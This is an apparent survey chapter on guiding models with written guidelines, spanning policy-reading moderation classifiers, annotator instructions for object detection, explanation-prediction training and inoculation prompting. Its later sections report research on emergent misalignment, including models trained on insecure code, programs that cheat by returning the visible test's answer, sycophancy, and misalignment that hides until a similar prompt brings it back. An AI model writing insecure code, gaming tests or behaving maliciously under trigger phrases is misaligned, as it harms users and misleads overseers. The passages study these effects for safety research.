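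Training rewards a model for reading the guidelines only if they vary. *GoLLIE* (2023) describes a language model fine-tuned to follow the guidelines of information-extraction datasets, where the task is to pick out particular kinds of facts from a text. The model did better on unseen tasks than earlier models that weren't given guidelines or weren't trained to follow them. Kim, Islamaj and colleagues note that GoLLIE receives its guidelines in a code-like format, as label names with descriptions and a few examples, which leaves little room for a long document full of edge cases.

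*Instruction-Tuning LLMs for Event Extraction with Annotation Guidelines* (2025) applies the idea to event extraction, where a model must identify what happened and who took part in which role. Guidelines improved performance by helping the model distinguish similar event types, where the type's name alone is least informative. They helped with both rare and common types, and with a model of only one billion parameters. Many datasets come without usable guidelines, so the researchers also tried five ways of generating them automatically.

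### Classifiers that read a policy

An ordinary content moderation model learns fixed categories such as "hate speech", so a platform has to retrain it when the rules change. A policy-reading classifier instead receives the rules as text with each post and predicts whether the post breaks them, so a moderator can change the classifier's task by editing the rules.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two open models of this kind, which reason about the policy before they answer. In one test, each model received several policies at once and had to classify a text correctly under all of them. The larger model succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 32.5% for the model it was built from. This is a strict measure, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies,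 with independent errors, would get all five right only about 47% of the time. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than these models working from the policy alone, so the written policy may not be the best source for a stable rule with plenty of data.

### Training on contradictory policies

A classifier can have a policy in its prompt and still label posts by how offensive they are in general. If most policies prohibit most offensive posts, that shortcut gets most training labels right. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, designed a training set in which the shortcut fails, because the same post appears under several conflicting policies and its label changes with the policy.

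Suppose a post is a violation under policy A and acceptable under policy B. A model that ignores the policy must assign the same probability of a violation, p, in both cases. Its combined loss is

−log p − log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is about 1.39. A model that uses the policy can bring the loss close to zero. The pair is a disambiguating example that separates "follow the written policy" from "flag what looks offensive".

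Such pairs have to be common, however. If they make up a tenth of the training data, a model that ignores the policy can still get 95% of its answers right. The pairs also force the model to use the policy, but it could do so without understanding it, by learning to recognize each policy by its length or style and memorizing how strict it is.

Chakrabarti and colleagues guarded against this by writing many policies. For each of seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales, they wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser ones in different words. In some areas, they then made three to five versions of each policy that differed only in a detail, such as whether one group counted as protected. These versions are worded almost identically, so the model has to take the detail into account.

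The policies also have to be clear. A rule against "offensive content" gives no better guide than the general sense of offensiveness. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore had a language model reword each draft policy, and an automated system labeled the same posts under both wordings. Where the labels differed, people reviewed the posts and revised the policy, until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9.

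The result is CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model. The test used new posts and policy versions that were not in the training set, except that one hate speech test came from an outside dataset, Ethos.

| Area | CoPE, F1 | GPT-4o, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84% | 84% |
| Toxicity | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

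These are good results for a small model, but the unseen policies closely resembled the training policies, and most of the test labels came from the same process as the training labels. The lead authors also work for Zentropi, the company behind CoPE. On Ethos, two older classifiers with fixed categories scored 83% and 82%, almost as high as CoPE, so reading a policy brings little advantage when the policy matches the usual idea of hate speech.

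*SingGuard* (2026) describes a similarly trained classifier for text and images. Its training data present the same content under different rules, with the label recomputed each time. The rules also vary in order, number and title, which makes it harder for the classifier to memorize a policy by its appearance. In principle, the method would also suit reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. If the correct ranking of two answers reversed whenever the written principles changed, a reward model would have to use the principles to rank them correctly.

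### Policies outside the training set

In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) tested their classifier on policies less closely related to its training. Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and answers one yes-or-no question about a text or image, such as whether it promotes violence. It was trained on examples that pair the same content with a question that fits and one that almost fits. For testing, the researchers designed a separate set of 52 categories with different names and boundaries. In a typical test pair, one text describes physical violence and the other describes a kidnapping, and the question for both is whether the text describes deliberate physical harm. A classifier that merely detected harmful content would answer yes to both.

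Shieldstral scored an F1 of 91.3% on this test, and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1%. The larger model is much slower because it writes out its reasoning before answering, while Shieldstral answers in a single step.

To see where the ability came from, Calvi and colleagues tested earlier stages of the model on a validation set built from the same categories. Training on public safety data gave an F1 of 61.1%, adding about 4.4 million generated examples, many of them near-miss pairs, raised it to 84.4%, and combining the parameters of several versions raised it to 88.7%. The 84.4% is less impressive than it looks, because about 62% of the correct answers in this set were "yes", and a classifier that always said yes would have had an F1 of about 77%. Accuracy is easier to interpret, and it rose from 62.7% to 77.6% and then to 86.1%.

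*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) introduces an image benchmark that includes policy definitions held out from training and a separate score for images whose correct label changes with the policy.

### Removing a single rule

An overall score cannot show which part of a policy a classifier used. To find out, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that broke a rule and removed only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict changed from "unsafe" to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained to apply written policies, did so in only 36%.

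When Li and colleagues removed all the rules from the policy, DynaGuard almost stopped reporting violations. It needed some policy in the prompt, but often not the rule that the conversation had broken. This resembles the finding that language models learned better with an irrelevant sentence in the prompt than with none. The comparison may make Qwen3-4B look better than it should, because that model found few violations in the first place. With the full policy, its F1 was 26.9%, against DynaGuard's 56.6%.

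The order of the rules also affected accuracy, although it should not have. On another dataset, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2% when Li and colleagues reordered the rules. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by less than three percentage points without reasoning and did not fall with reasoning.

*DynaGuard* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Its model treated instructions from the IFEval benchmark as new policies and reported where another model's answers broke them, which helped the other model correct itself. The two findings can both be true, because a classifier may recognize violations of a new rule and still report a violation after the rule is removed, if the content looks bad enough. Only the test that removes a rule puts the written policy in conflict with what the model has learned to treat as harmful.

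Li and colleagues train their classifier, LPG, with a different list of rules for each example, and it has to identify the rule that a conversation broke. The 4-billion-parameter version averaged 84.5% accuracy on benchmarks of the same kind as its training data and ran about eleven times as fast as Qwen3-4B with reasoning.

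## Annotator instructions for recognizing objects in images

An object detector draws a box around each object of certain classes in a picture and names the object's class. Like the annotators of the disease corpus, people who label pictures for detectors need guidelines on what counts and where each object begins and ends. These often combine text with example pictures. A detector usually gets only the finished labels, or just the class names.

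### Why a class name can mislead a detector

In nuImages, a dataset of street scenes for self-driving research, the cab of a truck and its trailer are separate objects. *Revisiting Few-Shot Object Detection with Vision-Language Models* (Madan, Peri and colleagues, 2023) shows a detector that puts one box around the whole vehicle and calls it a truck. The dataset's box for a bicycle includes the rider, but the detector leaves the rider out. Both answers are fine in everyday English, but they don't match the dataset's definitions.

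The nuImages guidelines for "barrier" are no easier to guess. Annotators mark temporary metal, concrete or water-filled barriers placed to redirect traffic. They mark adjoining barriers separately and leave out permanent ones. A detector given only the word "barrier" would have no basis for excluding permanent barriers.

Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, chose datasets in which such problems are common. One covers volleyball, where a "block" is a defensive jump at the net. Another covers waste sorting, where "hard plastic" and "soft plastic" are separate classes. Its instructions define hard plastic as rigid and soft plastic as flexible and often see-through, like a bag or wrapper. Annotators must also skip soft plastic that is mixed with other materials, a rule nobody could work out from the class name.

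In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found similar mismatches when models listed the objects in a picture without locating them. A name may have several senses, be too broad, or fail to capture the intended concept. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL did worst on ambiguous categories such as "mask", "tape" and "marker".

One method for reducing false tags used GPT-4o to write a clearer description of each category, name the broader group it belongs to, and list similar categories that it does not include. Combined with a first pass that shortlisted likely tags, this raised the precision of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on a set of everyday photographs from 77.1% to 85.3%, but lowered recall from 90.3% to 87.3%. Because GPT-4o wrote the descriptions from the category names and common usage, this method could not reveal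 an unusual convention such as counting the rider as part of the bicycle.

### Mean average precision

To score a detector, a program compares each of its boxes with the box a person drew:

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap / total area the two boxes cover

A detector's box counts as correct if it has the right class and its intersection over union (IoU) with the annotated box reaches a threshold, usually at least 0.5. Suppose the annotated box covers only a truck's cab, which takes up a quarter of the box the detector draws around the whole vehicle. The IoU is then 0.25, so the detection counts as false and the cab as missed, even though the detector recognized the truck.

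The program then ranks all the boxes for a class by the detector's confidence and works down the list, measuring precision as recall rises. The class's average precision is the average of these values, and mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean over all classes, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. The standard version also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so boxes have to fit closely to score well.

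### The case for giving models the annotators' instructions

Users often deal with a mismatch by trying different words until the detector does what they want. Madan and colleagues argue for instead giving the model what human annotators get, a description of each class and a few example pictures. The text can state exceptions, and the pictures can show things that are hard to put into words, such as "debris", a catch-all class in nuImages.

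Their experiments support combining words and pictures. MQ-GLIP, a detector that accepts both, scored 17.0 mAP on nuImages with class names alone, 14.1 with ten example images per class, and 21.4 with both.

However, the text prompts in these experiments contained only class names and synonyms, so the experiments did not test the instructions. Madan and colleagues took the synonyms from the nuImages guidelines, and adding them raised the score of another detector, Detic, only from 14.4 to 14.9. The synonyms for "barrier" included "fence", "bollard" and "guard rail". Many fences and guard rails are permanent, so the list left out the exception in the full text.

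They also had GPT-4o describe the example pictures and added the descriptions to MQ-GLIP's prompt. This raised overall mAP by less than a point, but average precision for "pushable-pullable" objects, such as carts and bins, rose from 3.6 to 15.3. The average for the rarest classes, which include this one, fell from 10.3 to 9.4, so the descriptions seem to have made some other rare classes harder to detect.

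### Roboflow100-VL

Robicheaux and colleagues built Roboflow100-VL, a benchmark in which every class has instructions. It contains 100 datasets from Roboflow Universe, a site where people share labelled pictures. The benchmark has 564 classes and 164,149 pictures, including X-rays, aerial photographs, thermal images and documents. The researchers left out datasets of common objects and spent 1,693 hours labelling, reviewing and preparing the rest.

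Few of the original datasets had published guidelines, so GPT-4o drafted new ones. Its prompt contained the nuImages guidelines as an example, information about the dataset, the class names and some labelled pictures. GPT-4o often used the class names rather than the pictures, so its drafts were vague when a name was uninformative. People then checked all the drafts for errors and added missing visual details.

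The main test added these instructions to a prompt that already listed the class names. In some versions, the models also received labelled example pictures.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-VL 72B, mAP | Gemini 2.5 Pro, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Class names | 5.4 | 13.3 |
| With instructions | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| With example pictures | – | 9.2 |
| With instructions and example pictures | 7.5 | 9.2 |

Instructions helped Qwen2.5-VL in all seven of the benchmark's subject areas and hurt Gemini 2.5 Pro in all seven. On plants and animals, Gemini's score fell from 22.4 to 9.9. (One table in the paper gives Gemini only 5.6 with class names, which would turn its overall loss into a small gain. Two other results in the paper agree with the 13.3.)

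Robicheaux and colleagues suggest that these models learned detection from prompts with a rigid structure, so they have trouble using anything added to it. In another experiment that supports this, they left out the instructions and asked for one class at a time instead of all at once. Gemini's score fell from 13.3 to 8.6, and Qwen's rose from 5.4 to 7.6. The new format added no information about what the classes meant, yet it helped Qwen slightly more than the instructions did. The table may therefore reflect how each model responds to an unfamiliar prompt as much as how well it understands definitions.

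The quality of the instructions may also be a cause. Robicheaux and colleagues acknowledge that generated instructions may lack the nuances of guidelines that curators and annotators develop together. The generated instructions also often don't use the pictures to identify borderline cases and things not to label.

Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting. Every fine-tuned detector in the comparison beat every model that received examples or instructions in a prompt. GroundingDINO, a specialist detector that takes class names as text, scored 15.7 without further training and 33.3 after fine-tuning on ten labelled examples per class. It never received the instructions. Detectors trained on the full datasets scored about 55 to 59.

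Labelled examples therefore helped these detectors more than written definitions helped the general models. This does not show that the definitions contained less information, because the general models were poor at detection to begin with. They also gave no reliable confidence scores, so the researchers set every box's confidence to 1. Because average precision depends on ranking boxes by confidence, this put the general models at a disadvantage whatever the prompt contained.

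### Later models on the same benchmark

Gare, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *DetPO*, repeated the comparison with newer models on 20 of the 100 datasets.

| Model | Class names | With instructions | With instructions and example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 4.6 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 7.1 | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 10.4 | 11.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 10.7 | 11.9 | 9.8 |
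| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.9 | 23.0 | 23.9 |

Earlier, instructions sometimes did serious harm. Here they helped every model, though the benefit was again small. Gemini 3 Pro gained 1.1 points, much less than GPT-5 gained from guidelines on the disease corpus. Example pictures lowered the scores of all four Qwen models and slightly raised Gemini's.

The change between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro may be partly due to differences in experimental set-up. Gare and colleagues did not retest Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their set-up gave different results from the original experiment even for the same model. On these 20 datasets, Qwen2.5-VL 72B scored 7.1 with class names in their experiment but 5.0 in the original.

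They had more success when they used the example pictures to improve the text. In their method, DetPO, a model first describes what the labelled examples of a class have in common and how they differ from other classes. It then runs detection on the training pictures and looks at its worst mistakes. The model broadens the description if it missed an object and narrows the description after a false detection. DetPO repeats this process until the score stops improving, and uses a separate set of labelled pictures to choose which version to keep.

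In one example, a description of a sports action included the words "black jersey", a spurious feature. The model deleted those words because of a missed player, then added "actively jumping" because of a false detection. Anyone could read the description and cross out the jersey, whereas in an ordinary network such a shortcut would be hidden in the parameters. In the volleyball data, the method also learned to distinguish a serve, made behind the service line, from an attack at the net.

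DetPO raised the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 11.9 to 19.4 mAP. A further check, in which the model judged each box separately, raised the score to 21.6. But the new prompts also asked for a confidence score for each box, which improves average precision even if the description stays the same. On the training pictures, the rounds of correction added at most 2.8 points in any subject area, so much of the overall gain probably came from the first description and the confidence scores.

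With DetPO and the further check, Gemini 3 Pro reached about 26, still well below the 33.4 of the fine-tuned GroundingDINO. But Qwen3-VL 8B scored higher with a DetPO prompt (15.3) than after a light form of fine-tuning (13.2). Better prompts did not help Qwen3-VL on medical images, where its score stayed below 1. Gare and colleagues suggest that a model has to be reasonably capable at a task before a better description can help.

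### How people respond to longer text and to pictures

Human annotators don't automatically benefit from longer instructions either. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, tested this with pictures from keyhole surgery on the bowel, in which annotators had to outline the surgical instruments. The 864 annotators consisted of 156 professionals from four companies and 708 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person saw one of three sets of instructions:

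- **Minimal text:** 168 words on seven slides, covering the most common cases.
- **Extended text:** 446 words on ten slides, with counterexamples and uncommon cases.
- **Extended text with pictures:** 961 words on 16 slides, with annotated example pictures and rare cases.

Four annotators from each of the five providers worked on each of 234 video frames under each set of instructions, which gave 14,040 annotated images. The researchers compared the outlines with reference outlines using the Dice score:

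Dice = 2 × area of overlap / (area of the annotator's outline + area of the reference outline)

A score of 1 means that the outlines match exactly, and 0 means that they do not overlap. Rädsch and colleagues called a score of 0 a severe error, for example when an annotator missed an instrument.

Extended text made no significant difference. Across the five providers, severe errors rose by a median of 0.4%, and the median Dice score did not change. With pictures added, severe errors fell at every provider, by 13.6% to 52.3% (median 33.9%). The odds of a severe error were 0.37 times those with minimal text. Once annotators had found an instrument, they outlined it about equally well under all three sets of instructions. The pictures mainly helped them find instruments in difficult images, such as those with bad lighting or crossed instruments.

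The version with pictures also had more than twice as many words as the extended text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pictures. Increasing the text from 168 to 446 words had brought no benefit, so the words added with the pictures are a less likely explanation. However, some of them described rare cases that the shorter versions omitted. The study used only one dataset, and a labelling company that employed the lead author paid for the annotations.

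The choice of annotators mattered more than the instructions they read. A professional's odds of making a severe error were 0.09 times those of a Mechanical Turk worker under the same conditions.

In these two sets of experiments, pictures helped people and additional text did not, but most of the Qwen models gained a little from text and lost accuracy with pictures. The tasks were different, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that instructions that work well for annotators will also work well in a prompt.

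Rädsch and colleagues also surveyed professional annotators and kept 298 responses after removing careless ones. The annotators named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of difficulty concentrating (50%) and poor images (45%). They expected both detailed text and pictures to improve their work, but only the pictures did.

### Datasets without published instructions

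A researcher who wants to give a model the original instructions often can't get them. Rädsch and colleagues examined the competitions registered over two years with MICCAI, the largest international society for medical image analysis. The society asks organizers for their labelling instructions in its reporting guideline, but 76% of the competitions reported none. The researchers did not count competitions that had a good reason to leave them out, for instance that the instructions would have helped entrants cheat.

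Annotator instructions are also missing for large general datasets. In *Thinking Like an Annotator*, Chang, Ferroni and colleagues (2023) report that they could not obtain the instructions for COCO, ADE20K or OpenImages, three widely used collections of labelled photographs. Without instructions, outsiders cannot tell whether a labelling choice is a mistake or follows a rule. In one driving dataset, for example, annotators were told not to label vehicles outside the drivable area, so if a detector found a car there, the detection would be counted as false.

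Chang and colleagues therefore generated instructions from the labelled pictures. For each class, their method starts with a list of related words and parts of pictures that show labelled objects. It pairs each word with each picture part and uses CLIP to search the training pictures for similar content. With CLIP's embeddings, a candidate x gets the score

score(x) = cos(word, x) + cos(example picture, x)

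The method keeps the pair that finds the class most accurately, then adds whichever pair improves the search most, up to four pairs. For "motorcycle", the selected pairs included an unusual three-wheeled model. For "pushable-pullable", they mostly showed rubbish bins, including one with large wheels paired with the word "wheelbarrow".

Image search scores measure how well a search finds pictures that contain a class, so they are not comparable with the detection scores above. On nuImages pictures that the method had not used, the generated pairs scored 15.4 mAP for image search, the words in the original instructions scored 8.8, and those words paired with the original example pictures scored only 3.1. However, the method chose its pairs for their performance in this kind of search, while the people who wrote the original instructions chose pictures to teach annotators.

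CLIP strongly favored the generated pairs, but people did not. Nine participants compared the generated and original pictures for 23 nuImages classes, with the original written description beside both sets, and picked the set they thought would guide them better. They chose the generated pictures 44% of the time, which suggests that these were nearly as useful as the originals. However, the participants did not label anything, and annotators can misjudge which instructions will improve their work, as did the professionals who expected longer text to help.

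The generated instructions contain no examples of what to leave out, so an annotator could not learn from them to skip permanent barriers. They are also limited by the labelled pictures they come from. For Waterbirds-100%, every example picture of a waterbird would also show water.

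## Descriptions, explanations and instructions used during training

Guidelines in a prompt affect a model only while they are in the prompt. Designers can also use text during training and leave it out afterwards, so any effect must come through the model's parameters. GALS, for example, used the phrase "a photo of a bird" to guide training, but the finished classifier never received it. Designers can also train a model to produce the text itself, or add an instruction to the training data and later remove it.

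### Predicting explanations

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train agents to find the odd one out among objects in a simulated room. In one experiment, the correct object was odd in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agents could not tell from the rewards which of the three mattered. In the test rooms, one object was odd in colour, another in shape and a third in texture, while a fourth was odd in none of these.

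Some agents also learned to predict explanations that a program generated in response to their actions. A typical explanation was "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". Each agent's explanations mentioned only one of the three features. The table shows how often agents chose the object that was odd in that feature.

| Feature | Trained without explanations | Trained to explain this feature |
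|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

The agents tended to rely on colour, the easiest feature to learn, when they were trained without explanations. Training with explanations led them to follow the explained feature more than 85% of the time, although the explanations didn't change which objects earned a reward.

The agent's network has a memory that combines what it has seen, and several output layers use that memory. One chooses actions and another writes the explanation, word by word. Leaving out some smaller terms, training minimizes

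loss = action loss + λ × [−Σ over t of log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_(t−1), memory)]

where w_t is word number t of the explanation. The second term is an auxiliary loss, which trains a network on a side task to improve what it learns for the main one. Lampinen and colleagues set λ to about 0.03 in their main experiments. To predict the word "horizontal-striped", the memory has to represent texture, which makes texture easier for the action layer to use as well. The rewards fit all three features equally well, so a small advantage of this kind can break the tie.

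The side task depended on the features being separable. The correct object was always odd in all three respects, but it might be a red striped triangle in one room and a green striped square in another, so the agents could learn what each word referred to.

Agents that received the explanations as input instead of predicting them did no better than agents without explanations. When agents did both, prediction helped less, presumably because the network could copy the text from input to output without learning anything about the objects. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a network can ignore an input more easily than a prediction target.

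Further experiments on ordinary odd-one-out tasks, where only one feature was odd, tested what made an explanation useful. Explanations chosen at random from all possible ones had no benefit. Explanations that fitted the room but not the agent's behaviour led to much slower learning. Agents that learned to reconstruct the whole image did not master the tasks, even though they received far more information than a sentence contains.

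These agents started with no knowledge of language and learned a small set of sentence templates through many repetitions. The program that wrote the explanations also had access to the right feature in every room, and it could as easily have built rooms in which the features did not coincide. Explanations are more useful where a person can say why an answer is right but cannot produce a disambiguating example. Evidence from language tasks is also less favourable. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Hase and Bansal that found no improvement from using explanations as targets.

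The effect also appeared without reinforcement learning. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the confounded experiment with agents that only imitated recordings of an expert. These agents also followed whichever feature they had learned to explain. In a separate test, the researchers gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, four worked examples in its prompt. Only two of three features ever mattered in the examples, and the third mattered in the test. Chinchilla could find and use the third feature only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

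### Giving an agent its goal in words

A designer can also tell an agent its goal directly. *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, a 2023 master's thesis with a repository on GitHub, starts from the idea that a reward is a very compressed message. In CoinRun, the same rewards fit "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end", whereas a sentence can say which one the designer meant. The thesis therefore studies agents whose actions depend on both the situation and a written task:

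π(a | s, Z)

Here π is the probability of action a in situation s, and Z is an encoding of the task description.

This text is still present when the agent is in use, unlike an explanation that the agent predicts. But the agent has to learn what the text means. If the coin were always at the right-hand end in training, the agent could treat "get the coin" as a command to go right. The designer would need the same kind of varied training as CoPE, with different instructions for the same level and rewards for different actions depending on the instruction.

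### Inoculation prompting

The texts so far describe what the designer wants. Inoculation prompting instead adds to the training data an instruction that requests a trait the designer does not want, then removes the instruction when people use the model. Two teams (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues) introduced it in October 2025, in papers whose titles both begin with *Inoculation Prompting*.

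Tan and colleagues' simplest case involves harmless traits. They rewrote all the answers to short maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on this data, and tested it on ordinary chat requests in English. Suppose the designer wants the capitals but not the Spanish. Every training answer has both, so no selection of examples can separate them. The versions below differ only in the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The test left this prompt out.

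| System prompt in training | Spanish in the test | Capitals in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | almost never | often |
| "You always capitalize your responses." | yes | almost never |

The separation was not perfect, since the Spanish prompt also made GPT-4.1 capitalize less reliably. This side effect did not appear when Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B.

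A more serious use is to reduce emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. A model trained on insecure code, for example, may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues tested three datasets that cause this: one of insecure code, one of answers that exploited flaws in how a task was scored, and one of only odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment on all three. The models still learned the narrow behaviours, including writing insecure code, perhaps because the prompt named the broad trait and not the narrow one.

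The content of the prompt mattered. With the insecure code, a prompt about subtle errors in the model's code also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors failed.

### Naming the spurious feature

In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues applied the method to a spurious feature while training Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. The spurious feature was ambiance, as in the restaurant reviews from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. Training reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4, and the others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern.

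The inoculation prompts told the model to rely on ambiance. One read, "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy the model had lost to the spurious correlation. Prompts that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance did much worse. It made little difference to add an instruction only at test time saying that any category of review could have any score.

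Each review came with tags listing the topics it mentioned, which made the false rule easy to learn and follow. The method also beat the alternatives in a version that had no tags and used food as the spurious feature. In both versions, the researchers already knew which feature was spurious, and they needed to know this to write the prompt.

The other three experiments dealt with unwanted behaviour. In one, Qwen 2 7B learned from programs that all cheated by returning the answer to the one visible test. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it wrote more correct programs after training than before, since even cheating programs can teach syntax. In another, Gemma 2B learned from maths conversations in which the user was always right, which taught it to agree with users. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this tendency, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed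 much of the benefit. The last experiment used rude but persuasive replies from an online forum, and most of the prompts made the model less rude.

### Why requesting a trait can suppress it

Both teams suggest that the prompt leaves the model with less to learn. As in instruction tuning, the loss for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. As an invented example, suppose that after an English question the model gives the first Spanish word of the answer a probability of 0.01. The loss is about 4.6. If adding "You always speak in Spanish" raises the probability to 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.05. Training pushes up the model's score for that word with a strength proportional to 1 − p, which falls from 0.99 to 0.05. The model still gives capitals a low probability under this prompt, so training has to teach them as before.

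If this is right, prompts that already bring out the trait before training should work best. In four sets of experiments, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt brought out the trait before training and how well it worked. However, some prompts worked even though none of them made the original Qwen 2 cheat on its programs.

Tan and colleagues tested the idea by creating their own association. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when its prompt was "You are Bob." and in capitals when it was "You are Alice." They then used these two prompts for inoculation. The Bob prompt worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, but the Alice prompt was weaker than a request for capitals.

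Another possibility is that the model learns the trait but shows it only when given the training prompt. A model that is malicious only after the words "You are a malicious, evil assistant" fits the training data perfectly and looks harmless without them. Both processes could occur in the same model.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on cruel and manipulative answers and found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to this "evil" trait. Without inoculation, training pushed the activity further in that direction. Inoculation prompts lowered the training loss and, unlike neutral prompts, brought the push close to zero. This fits the first account. But when the researchers removed the part of the training signal that lay along this direction, inoculation still protected the model as well as before, so the prompts must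 also work in some other way.

### A stated purpose

The 2025 study by Betley and colleagues that discovered emergent misalignment had already included a control that kept the assistant's answers the same but changed the users' requests. In the main dataset, the assistant gave users insecure code that they had not asked for. In the control, users asked for insecure code and said it was for educational purposes. Models trained on the control showed no emergent misalignment in the original tests.

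The code alone is consistent with an assistant that harms users, but also with one that does what they ask. The stated purpose makes the second description plausible, so a model can fit the data without becoming malicious in general. Tan and colleagues argue that these statements worked in a similar way to a fixed inoculation prompt, although they appeared in the users' messages and varied in wording.

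The protection was incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational data and added cues from the training prompts to the test questions. When a question said that the task was for educational purposes, the model fairly often gave misaligned answers of the kind the control had seemed to prevent. Stating the purpose during training had partly changed which prompts led to misaligned answers, as well as whether the model gave them at all.

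### Any change of prompt may have an effect

An inoculated model is always tested with a different prompt from the one used in training. If models tie what they learn to the training prompt, training with even an irrelevant prompt could make a trait disappear in the test. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* tests this in seven setups based on the two original papers. Some models were trained with irrelevant statements in the prompt, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise."

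In most setups, irrelevant statements suppressed at least one trait, sometimes about as much as a real inoculation prompt did. Emergent misalignment also tended to be weaker when training and testing used two different neutral prompts. In the Spanish-and-capitals setup, however, irrelevant prompts suppressed neither trait, while the real inoculation prompts suppressed both, including the one the researchers wanted to keep.

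If a fixed phrase causes the problem, varying it should help. Models trained with thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt usually recovered some of the desired trait, but in most setups the undesired trait came back too. The post concludes that inoculation is real and that part of its measured effect comes from the change of prompt. The size of that part depends on the setup. The experiments used fairly weak models, and each plotted result came from a single training run.

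Other controls make this explanation less likely. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one to avoid the programming language C#, did much worse than inoculation prompts. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, models kept 97% of the "evil" trait when trained with random sentences, 95% with neutral instructions, and 66% on average with prompts that asked for flattery, though results varied widely between the flattery prompts. But they also found that changing the system prompt between training and testing removed most of the trait that remained after inoculation. The training context therefore mattered in their experiments too, even though an arbitrary prompt was rarely enough to suppress the trait.

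They also confirmed the drawback of a fixed prompt. When the data taught flattery, the trait scored 94.1 out of 100 without inoculation, 5.6 on average with a single inoculation prompt, and 41.1 when each example drew one of three prompts at random. But when the "evil" answers were also in capitals, a single prompt stopped the model from learning the capitals, while the rate of capitals was 54.8% with three prompts and 99.4% without inoculation. A designer who measures only the unwanted trait would choose the single prompt and might not notice that it can also block wanted traits.

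### Similar prompts can bring the trait back

Tan and colleagues found that a short system prompt about code could bring back emergent misalignment in models inoculated against it. The paper gives the prompt as "You write insecure code" in one place and "You write secure code" in another. Neither version tells the model to be malicious, and neither was in the training data.

Dubiński and colleagues studied the problem with three datasets: insecure code, answers in the persona of Hitler, and obvious lies. Inoculated models did well on standard tests, but the inoculation prompt brought the misalignment back, as one might expect. So did harmless prompts with a similar form, and even prompts with the opposite meaning.

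The effect was weaker, but still present, when the model had generated its own training answers or when the answers included reasoning. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting when training its production models with reinforcement learning. A model trained this way probably learns from its own reasoning and answers, so the weaker effect may be more relevant there. Dubiński and colleagues, however, tested only supervised fine-tuning.

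Methods other than inoculation can also hide a trait in this way. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of recipes for fish with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this data gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A designer using any of these methods has to test the model on prompts that resemble the training data as well as on ordinary ones.

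### Showing where the trait should stop

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) traces both problems to underdetermination. When every example has the same inoculation prompt, the prompt is part of the confound, and the data do not determine whether the desired trait should continue without the prompt or whether a similar prompt should bring out the undesired one.

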